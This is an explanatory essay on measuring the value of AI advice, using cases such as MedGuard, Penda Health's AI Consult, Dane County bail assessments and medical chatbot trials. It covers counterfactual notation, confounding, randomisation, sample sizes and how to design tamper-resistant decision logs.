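# Measuring the value of AI advice by recording proposals, choices and outcomes

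## Advisors, executors and the record of a decision

An AI advisor is a system that proposes an action or a judgment but does not carry it out. The decision-maker receives the proposal and makes the final choice. The decision-maker is usually a person, such as a doctor, a judge or a hiring manager, but can also be another AI system that consults a stronger one. Developers tend to test advisors in isolation, by measuring how often their output is correct. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that such tests don't show what happens once a person uses the tool. To find out whether advice improved decisions, evaluators need a record of what the advisor proposed, what the decision-maker chose and what followed. A decision log holds this record, with one entry for each case.

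An executor, by contrast, carries out a task itself, and an evaluator can check the result directly.

### From input to result

MedGuard is an advisor that the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology built to catch doubtful prescriptions. To build its algorithm, the developers searched 1.3 billion prescriptions from Taiwan's national insurance records for drugs and diagnoses that tend to occur together. When a physician issues a prescription, MedGuard compares each drug with the diagnoses on the patient's chart. For example, azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, has little association with diabetes or insomnia, so a prescription that pairs it with those diagnoses triggers an alert. The alert also suggests diagnoses that would explain the drug. The physician can import one of them into the chart, type in a different one or decline, and MedGuard takes no further action.

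In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) followed the tool for a year in the outpatient departments of a hospital in Taichung. It flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, and physicians accepted at least one suggestion for 56.55% of those flagged. The study had no comparison group and did not examine whether accepted suggestions led to fewer adverse drug events, so it does not show whether accepting an alert helped any patient or declining one harmed any. AESOP is also among the paper's listed affiliations.

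A coding agent that fixes a software bug is an executor. It receives a description of the fault and the program's source code, and returns an edited version. The agent succeeds if tests show that the fault is gone and everything that worked before still works, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what a decision-maker did with its output. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from the history of real software projects, automates this kind of check. A model's code must pass new tests for a feature without breaking existing functions. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

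Direct checks can go wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests demanded details missing from the task description, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. For an older benchmark, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training. The auditors of SWE-Bench Pro could find the faults by reading the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, but rereading MedGuard's alerts would not show what happened to the patients.

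Whether a system is an advisor or an executor depends on its role, whatever software it runs on. The same coding agent becomes an advisor if it is only allowed to suggest changes, which a programmer then accepts or rejects.

### Proposal, choice, action and outcome

An advised decision involves four events: a proposal, a choice, an action and an outcome. Different parties control these events, as with AI Consult, an advisor used in the clinics of Penda Health, a primary care network in Nairobi.

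The people who design and use an advisor also shape its proposals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a clinician's notes during a patient's visit. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green signals no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda's staff chose the thresholds between the colours and when the model runs. They first considered running it only as the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained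 the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back.

The clinician decides whether to follow the tool's advice. Korom and colleagues show a case in which a red alert helped a clinician notice an unnecessary antibiotic and remove it from a prescription. The clinician could instead have acknowledged the alert and left the drug in place. Clinicians often follow the advice only in part. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the tool in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

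The action taken can differ from the one a decision-maker chose. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that some people pay the bail and go free, while some who only had to sign remain in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Whether a person goes home therefore depends on their money and on those other authorities, as well as on the judge's order.

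Nobody fully controls the outcome, because it depends not only on the action but also on the course of the illness, what the patient does at home and later care. The outcome is often known only later, and it usually happens to someone other than the person who saw the advice. Wang and Baiocchi note that a physician reads the alert, while the outcome of interest is the patient's. The researchers in the Nairobi trial therefore had to telephone patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to learn whether treatment had failed. They counted it as failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, had an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

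### One patient and two possible outcomes

Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi and one of the practitioners who deliver much of Kenya's primary care. While examining an infant, she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a sign of a possible heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started medication. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her. She told the station that on any other day she would have missed the sign and the child "would have just gone home".

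Four symbols are enough to describe such a case. *Z* is 1 if the decision-maker saw the advice and 0 if she did not. *R* is the advisor's recommendation; suppose here that it was "refer the child". *D*(*z*) is the decision under each value of *Z*, so *D*(1) is what Njeri decides with the advice and *D*(0) is what she decides without it. *Y*(*d*) is the outcome under each decision *d*, for instance the child's health a year later. Here *d* = 1 means a referral and *d* = 0 means sending the child home.

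| Symbol | Meaning | The infant's case | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* | Whether the advice was shown | 1 | Yes |
| *R* | What the advisor recommended | Refer (assumed) | Yes, if someone logs it |
| *D*(1) | Decision with the advice | Refer | Yes |
| *D*(0) | Decision without the advice | Send home, on Njeri's account | No |
| *Y*(1) | Outcome after a referral | Health under treatment | Yes, in time |
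| *Y*(0) | Outcome after going home | Unknown | No |

*Y*(0) is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the choice Njeri did not make. Follow-up cannot reveal it, because one child cannot both go to the specialist and go home untreated from the same visit. Sending a similar infant home would show only that infant's outcome, and sending this one home a month later would be a new case with an older child. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

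Njeri's remark is some evidence about *D*(0), though she already knew the diagnosis when she made it. It does not settle *Y*(0), because another clinician might have heard the murmur a week later, or nobody might have heard it until the child was gravely ill.

The effect of the advice on this child is *Y*(*D*(1)) − *Y*(*D*(0)), and the value of the advice is the average of that difference over many cases. If Njeri would have referred the child anyway, *D*(1) and *D*(0) are the same and the difference is zero.

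That last step assumes that the advice can affect the outcome only through the decision, which is why *Y*(*d*) has no *z* in it. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if a judge tells the arrested person about the algorithm's recommendation and the person behaves differently as a result. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, add that advice may change how someone carries out a decision, for example its timing or the effort behind it. If an alert leads Njeri to mark a referral as urgent, that referral differs from the one she would have written alone, even though *D* equals 1 in both cases.

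*R* and *Z* need separate symbols because a recommendation can exist without anyone seeing it. An evaluator can run the advisor without showing its recommendations and log them, as Wang and Baiocchi recommend. Their notation is the closest to the one used here. Ben-Michael and colleagues write *A* for the recommendation and use *Y* = 1 for the bad outcome, while McLaughlin and Spiess index the decision by the algorithm's recommendation rather than by whether anyone saw it.

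### Confounding, randomisation and propensity

One case never shows both the outcome of following the advice and the outcome of rejecting it, so evaluators compare groups of cases. Comparing cases in which decision-makers followed the advice with cases in which they rejected it is misleading when something influences both the choice and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. In Taichung, physicians accepted 96.59% of MedGuard's alerts in ophthalmology and none in rheumatology. If each department had 100 alerts, and 90% of the eye patients and 50% of the rheumatology patients recovered whatever the physician did with the alert (these recovery rates are invented), then 90% of the patients whose physicians followed the advice would recover, compared with about 51% of the others, even though the advice had no effect. An evaluator can correct this error by comparing patients within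 each department, but other confounders are not recorded. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a manager who receives an algorithm's hiring recommendation and also talks to the applicant. What she learns in conversation affects whether she follows the recommendation and is also related to how good a worker the applicant will be, but it is missing from the algorithm's records.

Randomisation deals with both sorts of confounder. If chance alone determines which cases receive the advice, the cases with and without it are alike on average, including in whatever only the decision-maker knows. In symbols, *Z* is independent of *D*(0), *D*(1), *Y*(0) and *Y*(1). Only the provision of advice is randomised, so the decision-maker can still reject it. In Dane County, researchers gave the judge a risk assessment for a random selection of cases, and the judge still made every bail decision. Agweyu and colleagues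 randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients, since a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool, AI Consult. Randomisation balances groups only on average, and with just 103 clinicians the groups could still differ by chance. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with AI Consult and 24 to the group without; another contributed 90 and 585. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, at 0.77 times the odds without it. The uneven clinics probably explain some of that reversal. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

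Propensity is the probability that an option was recommended, shown or chosen in a case. For showing advice, Ben-Michael and colleagues write it as *e*(*x*) = Pr(*Z* = 1 | *X* = *x*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts of the case. If a fair coin decides who receives the advice, the propensity is one half for everyone. Outside an experiment, evaluators have to estimate it, and the estimate helps only if *X* includes every factor that affected both who received the advice and the result. Evaluators can use propensities to correct an uneven comparison. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and shows the advice in 80 of the severe ones and 20 of the mild ones. Counting each advised severe case 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each advised mild case 1/0.2 = 5 times restores the original balance of 100 to 100. The correction fails where the propensity is 0 or 1. Physicians in rheumatology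 accepted none of MedGuard's alerts, so the hospital's log contains no rheumatology cases in which a physician followed an alert, and there is nothing to reweight.

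## What advice is worth, and why an advisor is harder to measure than an executor

In the notation of Njeri's case, the value of advice is:

*V* = E[*Y*(*D*(1)) − *Y*(*D*(0))]

E means the average over all cases, including those where the decision-maker ignored the advice. If *Y* is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, a *V* of 0.01 means one extra good outcome in every hundred cases.

As long as advice affects the outcome only through the decision, all of this value comes from cases in which the advice changed the decision:

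*V* = Pr(*D*(1) ≠ *D*(0)) × E[*Y*(*D*(1)) − *Y*(*D*(0)) | *D*(1) ≠ *D*(0)]

The value of advice is the share of decisions it changes multiplied by the average gain in those decisions. Advice that changes 5% of decisions and raises their success rate by 20 points raises the overall success rate by one point, as does advice that changes 20% of decisions and raises their success rate by 5 points.

McLaughlin and Spiess derive a similar formula for yes-or-no decisions. For a tool that advises clinicians on referrals, the formula adds up the benefit of the extra referrals they make because of the advice, then subtracts the benefit of the referrals they drop because of it. The average benefit of a referral across all patients is therefore a poor guide to the value of recommending one. Clinicians may already refer the obvious cases, so the advice changes only the doubtful ones, where a referral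 may do less good.

*D*(0) is the decision made with no advisor in place. It can differ from the decision made when an advisor is running but recommends nothing. A clinician used to alerts may take the lack of one as a sign that all is well, and skip a check she would otherwise have made. *V* includes the result of that change, even though the advisor made no recommendation.

### Equal accuracy, different value

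Suppose a person decides 100 cases, each with one right and one wrong answer, and gets 80 right. Advisor A always gives the answer the person has already reached, so it is also right in 80 cases but adds nothing. Advisor B is right in 80 cases too, including all 20 that the person gets wrong, so it is wrong in 20 of the cases that the person gets right.

A and B have the same accuracy, but B disagrees with the person 40 times and is right in half of those disagreements. What B is worth depends on which of its proposals the person follows:

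| Response to B's 40 disagreements | Cases right out of 100 | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Follows none | 80 | 0 |
| Follows all | 80 | 0 |
| Follows 10 right and 10 wrong proposals | 80 | 0 |
| Follows 15 right and 5 wrong proposals | 90 | +10 |
| Follows only the 20 right proposals | 100 | +20 |
| Follows only the 20 wrong proposals | 60 | −20 |

McLaughlin and Spiess compared advisors in an online experiment with 1,083 people. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants and could win a bonus for a correct decision. The participant knew which role the applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A perfectly rational decision-maker who knew either the role or the personality type would have been right 76% of the time.

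One algorithm recommended whatever was most likely to be correct given the personality type. Another left the engineers out of its calculation, because participants could judge them without help, and recommended the best choice for everyone else. The two algorithms differed on only one of the five personality types. Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time with no algorithm, 76.2% with the first and 81.6% with the second. Designing the algorithm around what participants already knew, rather than for its own accuracy, therefore raised the gain over no algorithm from 6.7 percentage points to 12.1.

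Participants also rejected the better advisor's advice more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%. Advice can therefore be good even if people often reject it, as long as they reject it when it is wrong. But participants had a chart showing how role and personality type determined an applicant's quality. Real managers don't have one, so the gains in real hiring could be much smaller.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) likewise argues that a less accurate model can be the better advisor if it does well on the cases the expert tends to get wrong.

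### Medical chatbots and the public

Chatbot users have to describe a problem before they can get advice about it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

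The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

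| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

People in the control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a chatbot. Relative to those sources, the chatbots had negative value for identifying the condition, and the study found no clear effect on the choice of action.

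Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where the models' knowledge got lost. Part of the loss came before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with more than 90% when given the full scenario.

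Users then did only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. The advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

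An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models probably wrote the direct prompts. The criticism has some force, because those prompts contained the complete scenario, which doctors had helped to write, and no ordinary patient arrives with such a text. A real service therefore could not reach 94.9% by removing the user. But the criticism does not affect the comparison with the control group, which is the one that measures the value of the advice.

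The study has other limits. The participants were not ill, and the researchers scored their answers instead of anyone's health. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

Tests without real users did not predict the result either. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than people did.

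Other users can gain a great deal from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 participants. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of answers, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of those with a model chose the right diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students may be better than the public at describing a case and judging a model's suggestions, but the two studies also used different cases, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the users.

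Researchers often ask whether a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. This is a stricter test than whether *V* is positive, because advice can improve a doctor's decisions and still leave them worse than the model's own. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that reported all three results, and the person with AI did best in only 16. A hospital considering automation would want to know whether the model does better alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues note that in some settings a human must make the final decision, for legal or other reasons.

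### How many cases an evaluation needs

Suppose an advisor makes a proposal in each of 10,000 cases. Before seeing each proposal, the decision-maker records the choice she would make, which is her provisional decision. Some radiologists already work in this order. Wolczynski and colleagues mention ClearRead Xray, which offers its advice only after the doctor has first read the image.

The proposal differs from the provisional decision in 2,000 cases, and the decision-maker switches in 1,000 of them. Suppose 80% of those 1,000 cases would have ended well under her provisional decisions, and 90% end well after she switches. The advice has then produced 100 extra good outcomes:

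*V* = (1,000 / 10,000) × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.01

The advice is worth one point. The 100 is a net figure, since switching might have rescued 150 cases and spoiled 50.

*V* leaves out the time people spend on advice. Wolczynski and colleagues include it by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a proposal contradicts the expert, whether or not she accepts it. On their account, a contradiction is worth raising only if the chance that she accepts it, times the expected improvement if she does, exceeds that penalty. In the example, she accepts half of the contradictions and gains 10 points when she does, so each contradiction brings an expected gain of 5 points, or one extra good outcome per 20 contradictions. If each took three minutes to resolve, that outcome would take an hour of her time.

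To detect a gain of one point, an evaluator could randomly show the advice in some cases and withhold it in others. A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

Here *p* is the success rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from the error rates evaluators usually choose, which are a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. To meet both, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. With *n* cases in each group, the standard error is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

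If the success rate is about 80% across all cases, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, and detecting a one-point difference takes 2.56 / 0.01² = 25,600 cases per group. By the same rule, detecting a 10-point difference between two executors takes 2.56 / 0.1² = 256 tasks per executor.

Detecting a one-point difference between two executors would also take 25,600 tasks per executor. The advisor is harder to measure because a 10-point improvement applies to only a tenth of its cases, which makes the average difference ten times smaller and the required sample a hundred times larger.

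A decision log can recover part of this loss. If the evaluator records provisional decisions in both groups, and also runs the advisor in the group that doesn't see its proposals, she can exclude every case in which the proposal and the provisional decision agree. The 100 extra good outcomes then fall among 2,000 cases instead of 10,000, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the success rate is still about 80%, she needs 1,024 disagreements per group, or about 5,120 cases per group. She can't compare only the cases where people switched, because nobody in the group without advice had the chance to switch.

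### From agreement to noise

Agreement can make an advisor look more influential than it is. In the example, 9,000 of the 10,000 final decisions match the proposal, so a log of only proposals and final decisions would show 90% acceptance. But in 8,000 of those cases, the decision-maker had already reached the same answer. An executor doesn't have this problem, because each task it completes is its own work, even if someone else would have done it the same way.

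People differ in how readily they follow advice, which affects an advisor's value but not a coding agent's pass rate. Wolczynski and colleagues point to evidence that people accept or reject advice partly according to their own confidence and the confidence that the AI reports, and either can be misplaced. McLaughlin and Spiess add that the response to one recommendation can depend on the advisor's other recommendations. A manager may give little weight to "hire" from an algorithm that recommends almost everyone. If its designers make it more selective, she may start to follow its remaining "hire" recommendations, even though those haven't changed. An evaluator therefore measures an advisor's value for particular people using a particular design, and the result may not hold for other people or designs.

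The log records only the outcomes of the options that were chosen. In the 1,000 cases where the decision-maker switched, it shows that 90% ended well, but not that 80% would have ended well under her provisional decisions. In the 1,000 cases where she rejected the proposal, it doesn't show how the proposal would have turned out. Rejected advice adds nothing to *V* because it changed no decision, but an evaluator would need that missing outcome to know whether she was right to reject it.

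McLaughlin and Spiess avoided this gap by inventing applicants whose quality they knew, and Bean and colleagues avoided it by using scenarios with agreed answers. Evaluators don't have such answers for real applicants and patients. With a coding agent, an evaluator can restore the original program and give the same bug to a different agent.

Large samples take time to collect, and waiting for outcomes adds to the delay. With two groups of 25,600, a trial needs 51,200 cases. A network of clinics that handles 1,000 suitable cases a week would need about a year, plus the time to follow up the last patients. An employer that makes 1,000 hiring decisions a year would need about 51 years. Meanwhile, the developer may replace the model, or users may learn when to distrust it. The leading pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so by the end of a year-long trial, the advisor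 being tested could easily be out of use.

Everything else that affects the outcome adds noise. A patient may recover after a poor decision or deteriorate after a good one. With a success rate of 80%, the outcome of a single case has a standard deviation of 0.4, 40 times the average gain of 0.01 that the evaluator is looking for. Measurement is even harder when the outcome is rare, as in the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, where treatment seldom failed in either group. Software tests can be faulty too, but a sound test usually gives the same result when rerun on the same code.

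### Executors with vague or slow goals

Coding agents are unusually easy to check, but some executors are in several respects as hard to measure as an advisor to a hospital or a court. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run customer service at one branch for a year, with the goal of making customers more loyal. The company has to decide what counts as loyalty, wait for the year to end, and separate the effects of the agent's work from those of prices and competitors. It also cannot repeat the year with a different agent.

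A vague goal makes either role hard to measure. In a statistics blog post about a paper with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, Jessica Hullman says that a well-defined decision problem needs a set of possible actions, an uncertain state of the world that affects the payoff, a model of how the available information relates to that state, and a rule for scoring each action. She and her co-authors examined 35 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions, and only six had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Without a scoring rule, the company cannot tell whether its agent did well, and it would have the same problem if a human with an AI advisor did the job instead.

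Even so, an executor with a slow and vague goal is easier to measure than an advisor. Once the company has settled on a score, it could place one agent in 256 branches and a second agent in 256 similar ones. If 80% of branches reach the loyalty target with the first agent and 90% with the second, the company could probably detect the difference after a year. If an agent only advises the branch managers, and its advice changes what they do in a tenth of the branches, the same 10-point gain in those branches would average out to 1 point overall. The company would have to wait the same year and would need 25,600 branches in each group.

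Advice can also be quick to check. If a programmer rejects a coding agent's suggestion, an evaluator can still run the tests on the rejected code, and the same may be possible when one AI system advises another. The tests show without delay, and with little noise, how the rejected option would have performed. The evaluator still has to find out how often the suggestions change what the programmer does.

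The problems of agreement and uptake therefore arise from the advisor's role, while missing alternatives, delay and noise arise mostly from the task. The two sets of problems often occur together. Ben-Michael and colleagues observe that humans still make the final decisions in many settings, especially when the stakes are high. In medicine, bail and hiring, this means AI advises on decisions that nobody can rerun and whose results are slow to appear.

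## Recording the proposal and the choice

When nobody can rerun a decision, an evaluator has one chance to record how it was made. She can often add the outcome later from hospital or court files. But only the doctor or judge knows what they would have done without the advice, and even they can't be sure once they have read it.

### One entry, field by field

Imagine a clinic whose advisor reads the clinician's notes during a visit and suggests what to do next. To measure its value, the clinic runs the advisor at every visit but shows the proposal at a random half of them. On 11 June a 52-year-old man comes in with a swollen, painful calf. He may have strained a muscle, or he may have a clot in a deep vein, which can kill him if it breaks loose and reaches his lungs. The log entry for his visit might look like this:

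| Stage | Field | Invented entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Case identifier | Visit 20417 | Every estimate, because nobody can match the entry to the outcome |
| | Information available | Copy of the notes at 10:41: man, 52, calf swollen and painful for two days, played football on Sunday | Comparison of similar cases; any fair grade of the decision |
| | Provisional decision | Muscle strain; rest, review in a week, return at once if breathless | Share of decisions that the advice changed |
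| The proposal | Full text | Possible clot; scan the leg within 24 hours; tell him to return at once if breathless | Expert review of the advice |
| | Ranked alternatives | 1. Scan within 24 hours. 2. Blood test today, scan if positive. 3. Rest and review | Evidence that a choice other than the top one came from the advisor |
| | Confidence | 70% that option 1 is best | Test of whether the advisor is right more often when it is more confident |
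| | Forecast with a date | Emergency admission by 11 July: 1% after option 1 or 2, 3% after option 3 | Check of the advisor's forecasts against events |
| | Model and prompt version | Model 4.2, prompt 12 | Any estimate for one particular advisor |
| | Group and display | Chance assigned the visit to advice; software displayed it (*Z* = 1) | Comparison of outcomes with and without advice |
| | Propensity of showing | 0.5 | Correction for cases that had a higher chance of advice |
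| After the advice | Seen | Opened 10:42, closed 10:43 | Distinction between rejected and unread advice |
| | Final decision | Blood test today, scan if positive, return at once if breathless | Uptake, and every estimate about rejected advice |
| | Edits | Replaced the scan with a blood test | Measure of how much of the proposal survived |
| | Reason for rejection | No scan appointment before Thursday | Sorting of rejections by cause |
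| | Further information sought | Measured both calves | Cost of the advice in time and tests |

If chance determines who receives the advice, an evaluator needs only the case identifier, the group, the propensity and, later, the outcome to estimate *V*. The other fields show where the value comes from or, like the provisional decision, help her estimate it from fewer cases.

The entry holds a copy of the notes instead of a link to the patient's record, because the record keeps changing. A week later it might include a scan result, which an expert grading the clinician's choice would struggle to ignore. That grade is a process measure, which rates how well the clinician decided given what she knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. If the advisor is a chatbot, the log needs the facts of the case as well as the user's messages. In the British study of medical chatbots, many users left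 important facts out of their first message, and the researchers could tell only because they had the full scenarios.

Instead of following her own plan, the clinician chose a blood test, which was second on the advisor's ranked list. If the log held only the advisor's top proposal, an evaluator would conclude that she had rejected the advice and thought of the blood test herself.

A forecast needs a date, because "he may need emergency care" can never be proved wrong. It also needs a probability for each option, since only the forecast for the option the clinician chose can be checked against what happens. If the advisor forecasts a 3% risk of emergency admission for each of 1,000 patients who then go home to rest, about 30 of them should need it.

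Developers can update a model or a prompt without changing the product's name, so the log needs a version field. Without it, any average would combine results from the old advisor and the new one. Settings that shape the proposals, such as the thresholds between AI Consult's colours, belong in the same field. The full text of the advice isn't always available to store. For example, Anthropic's advisor tool, which lets one AI model consult a stronger one, can return the advice in encrypted form.

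The log should record the propensity for each visit, because propensities are hard to reconstruct afterwards, especially if the clinic changes them. It might, for example, show the advice at half of its visits in winter and at 90% in summer. Manning's *Counterfactual evaluations*, a textbook chapter on estimating what would have happened if an AI model had decided differently, also recommends logging all possible actions, their probabilities and the context.

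### Locking the entry before the outcome

Njeri's provisional decision is better evidence of what she would have done without AI Consult than her later recollection is, because she commits to the decision before she sees the proposal or the outcome.

The log loses this advantage if people can fill it in or change it later. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the decision-maker switched to the advisor's proposal in 1,000 of them, and 900 of those ended well. Now suppose she enters her provisional decisions only after learning the outcomes, and in half of the 900 successes she honestly but wrongly remembers planning the same thing. Those 450 cases now look like agreement, so the advisor gets no credit for them. The log shows 550 switches, of which 450 ended well, so the success rate after a switch appears to be 82% instead of 90%.

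This error would invalidate a comparison restricted to disagreements, which works only if the outcome can't influence which cases count as disagreements. It wouldn't affect a randomised comparison of all cases with and without advice, because that comparison doesn't use provisional decisions.

The software can prevent this by locking the provisional decision before it displays the proposal, and locking the final decision and the reason when the clinician signs the order. If she later spots a mistake, she adds a correction with its own timestamp, and the original stays in place. If the blood test comes back positive the next day and she orders a scan, that order is a new decision with its own entry under the same case identifier.

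A clinic that evaluates its own advisor may also want to prove to outsiders that nobody has rewritten the log. For each entry, the software can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the entry does, and send it to an independent party the same day. The hash can show that the entry hasn't changed since then, but not that the clinician was honest or careful when she wrote it.

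### Partial uptake and missing advice

Clinicians followed many of AI Consult's red alerts only in part. If the expert reviewers had had only two labels, "followed" and "not followed", they could have reported an uptake of 19.5% or 76.8%, depending on how they counted the partial cases.

A log can avoid that choice by splitting the proposal into parts and recording whether each part was in the provisional decision and in the final one. For the man with the swollen calf, that gives:

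| Part of the proposal | In provisional decision | In final decision | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a clot | No | Yes | Adopted |
| Scan within 24 hours | No | No | Rejected |
| Tell him to return at once if breathless | Yes | Yes | Already planned |

The advisor persuaded the clinician to test for a clot but not to use a scan, and it deserves no credit for the warning about breathlessness. A single label of "partly followed" would hide these distinctions. If the proposal advises against something the clinician had planned, such as a drug, the drug should have its own line, with a code for whether she dropped it. When the decision is an amount, such as a dose or a sum of bail, the log should record the amounts before and after the advice. Entries should be this detailed because evaluators can group them into broad categories later but can't recover details that nobody recorded.

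An empty proposal field is just as ambiguous, because the advisor may have found nothing to suggest or the evaluation may have withheld its proposal. If the advisor found nothing, as when AI Consult returns green, the entry should be *R* = "no concern" with *Z* = 1, because even a green signal can change what a clinician does. If the evaluation withheld a proposal, the entry should contain the proposal with *Z* = 0. If a clinician ignores AI Consult's yellow bell, *Z* is still 1 because the software displayed the advice, and the "seen" field records that she didn't open it.

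The advisor may also have been offline. If it crashes at a visit randomly assigned to advice, *Z* is 0, but the evaluator still counts the visit in the group assigned to advice when comparing outcomes. Crashes may be more common at busy hours, when patients wait longer and get less attention. Moving those visits into the group without advice would then make that group look worse and the advisor look better. Visits with unopened alerts also stay in their assigned group. Clinicians choose which alerts to open, so comparing patients whose clinicians opened the alert with everyone else would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed.

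### The price of a provisional decision

If a clinician takes 20 seconds to enter a provisional decision, the comparison restricted to disagreements, with its 5,120 cases per group, requires about 57 hours of clinicians' time. Without provisional decisions, the study would have to follow about 41,000 more cases. A clinic that already records outcomes routinely could do this with little extra work, though the study would take longer. If researchers have to telephone every patient, as they did in the Nairobi trial, following the extra cases would take much more time than entering the provisional decisions.

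A more serious concern is that asking for a provisional decision may change the final one. People who have committed to an answer may stick to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who has written "muscle strain" may find it harder to accept that the patient needs a scan. The evaluation would then understate the value of the advice in a clinic that never asks for a provisional decision. But asking could also help, because a clinician who has thought the case through can more easily notice bad advice.

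The clinic can measure the combined effect by asking for a provisional decision at a random half of the visits where it shows advice. Suppose final decisions match the proposal at 90% of the visits where it asks and at 94% of those where it doesn't. Asking has then made people less likely to agree with the advisor. Whether that helps depends on whether the advisor was right in those cases, so the evaluator also has to compare outcomes. Detecting a difference that small would need a large sample.

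A provisional decision can also be a poor estimate of *D*(0), the decision the clinician would make without advice. If she knows a proposal is coming, she may enter the first thing that occurs to her and think it through later. She would then have made some of her later changes even without the advice. The group without advice provides an estimate of how often this happens. If clinicians in that group change 4% of their provisional decisions before finalising them, and clinicians who see the advice change 14%, the advice accounts for roughly 10 of those 14 percentage points. This comparison works only if clinicians in both groups enter their provisional decisions without knowing whether advice will follow.

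Some AI advisors respond only after the clinician has recorded a provisional decision, so nobody needs to ask for one. The prescription that triggers a MedGuard alert is already a provisional decision, and so are the diagnosis and medications in the notes that AI Consult sends to its model. To use these drafts, the clinic only has to save each version before the alert appears. Clinicians already write them during ordinary care, so using them takes no extra time and doesn't anchor clinicians to their first decision any more than ordinary use does. Clinicians may still write them less carefully over time if they start relying on the advisor to catch their mistakes.

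### Gaps and unreliable entries

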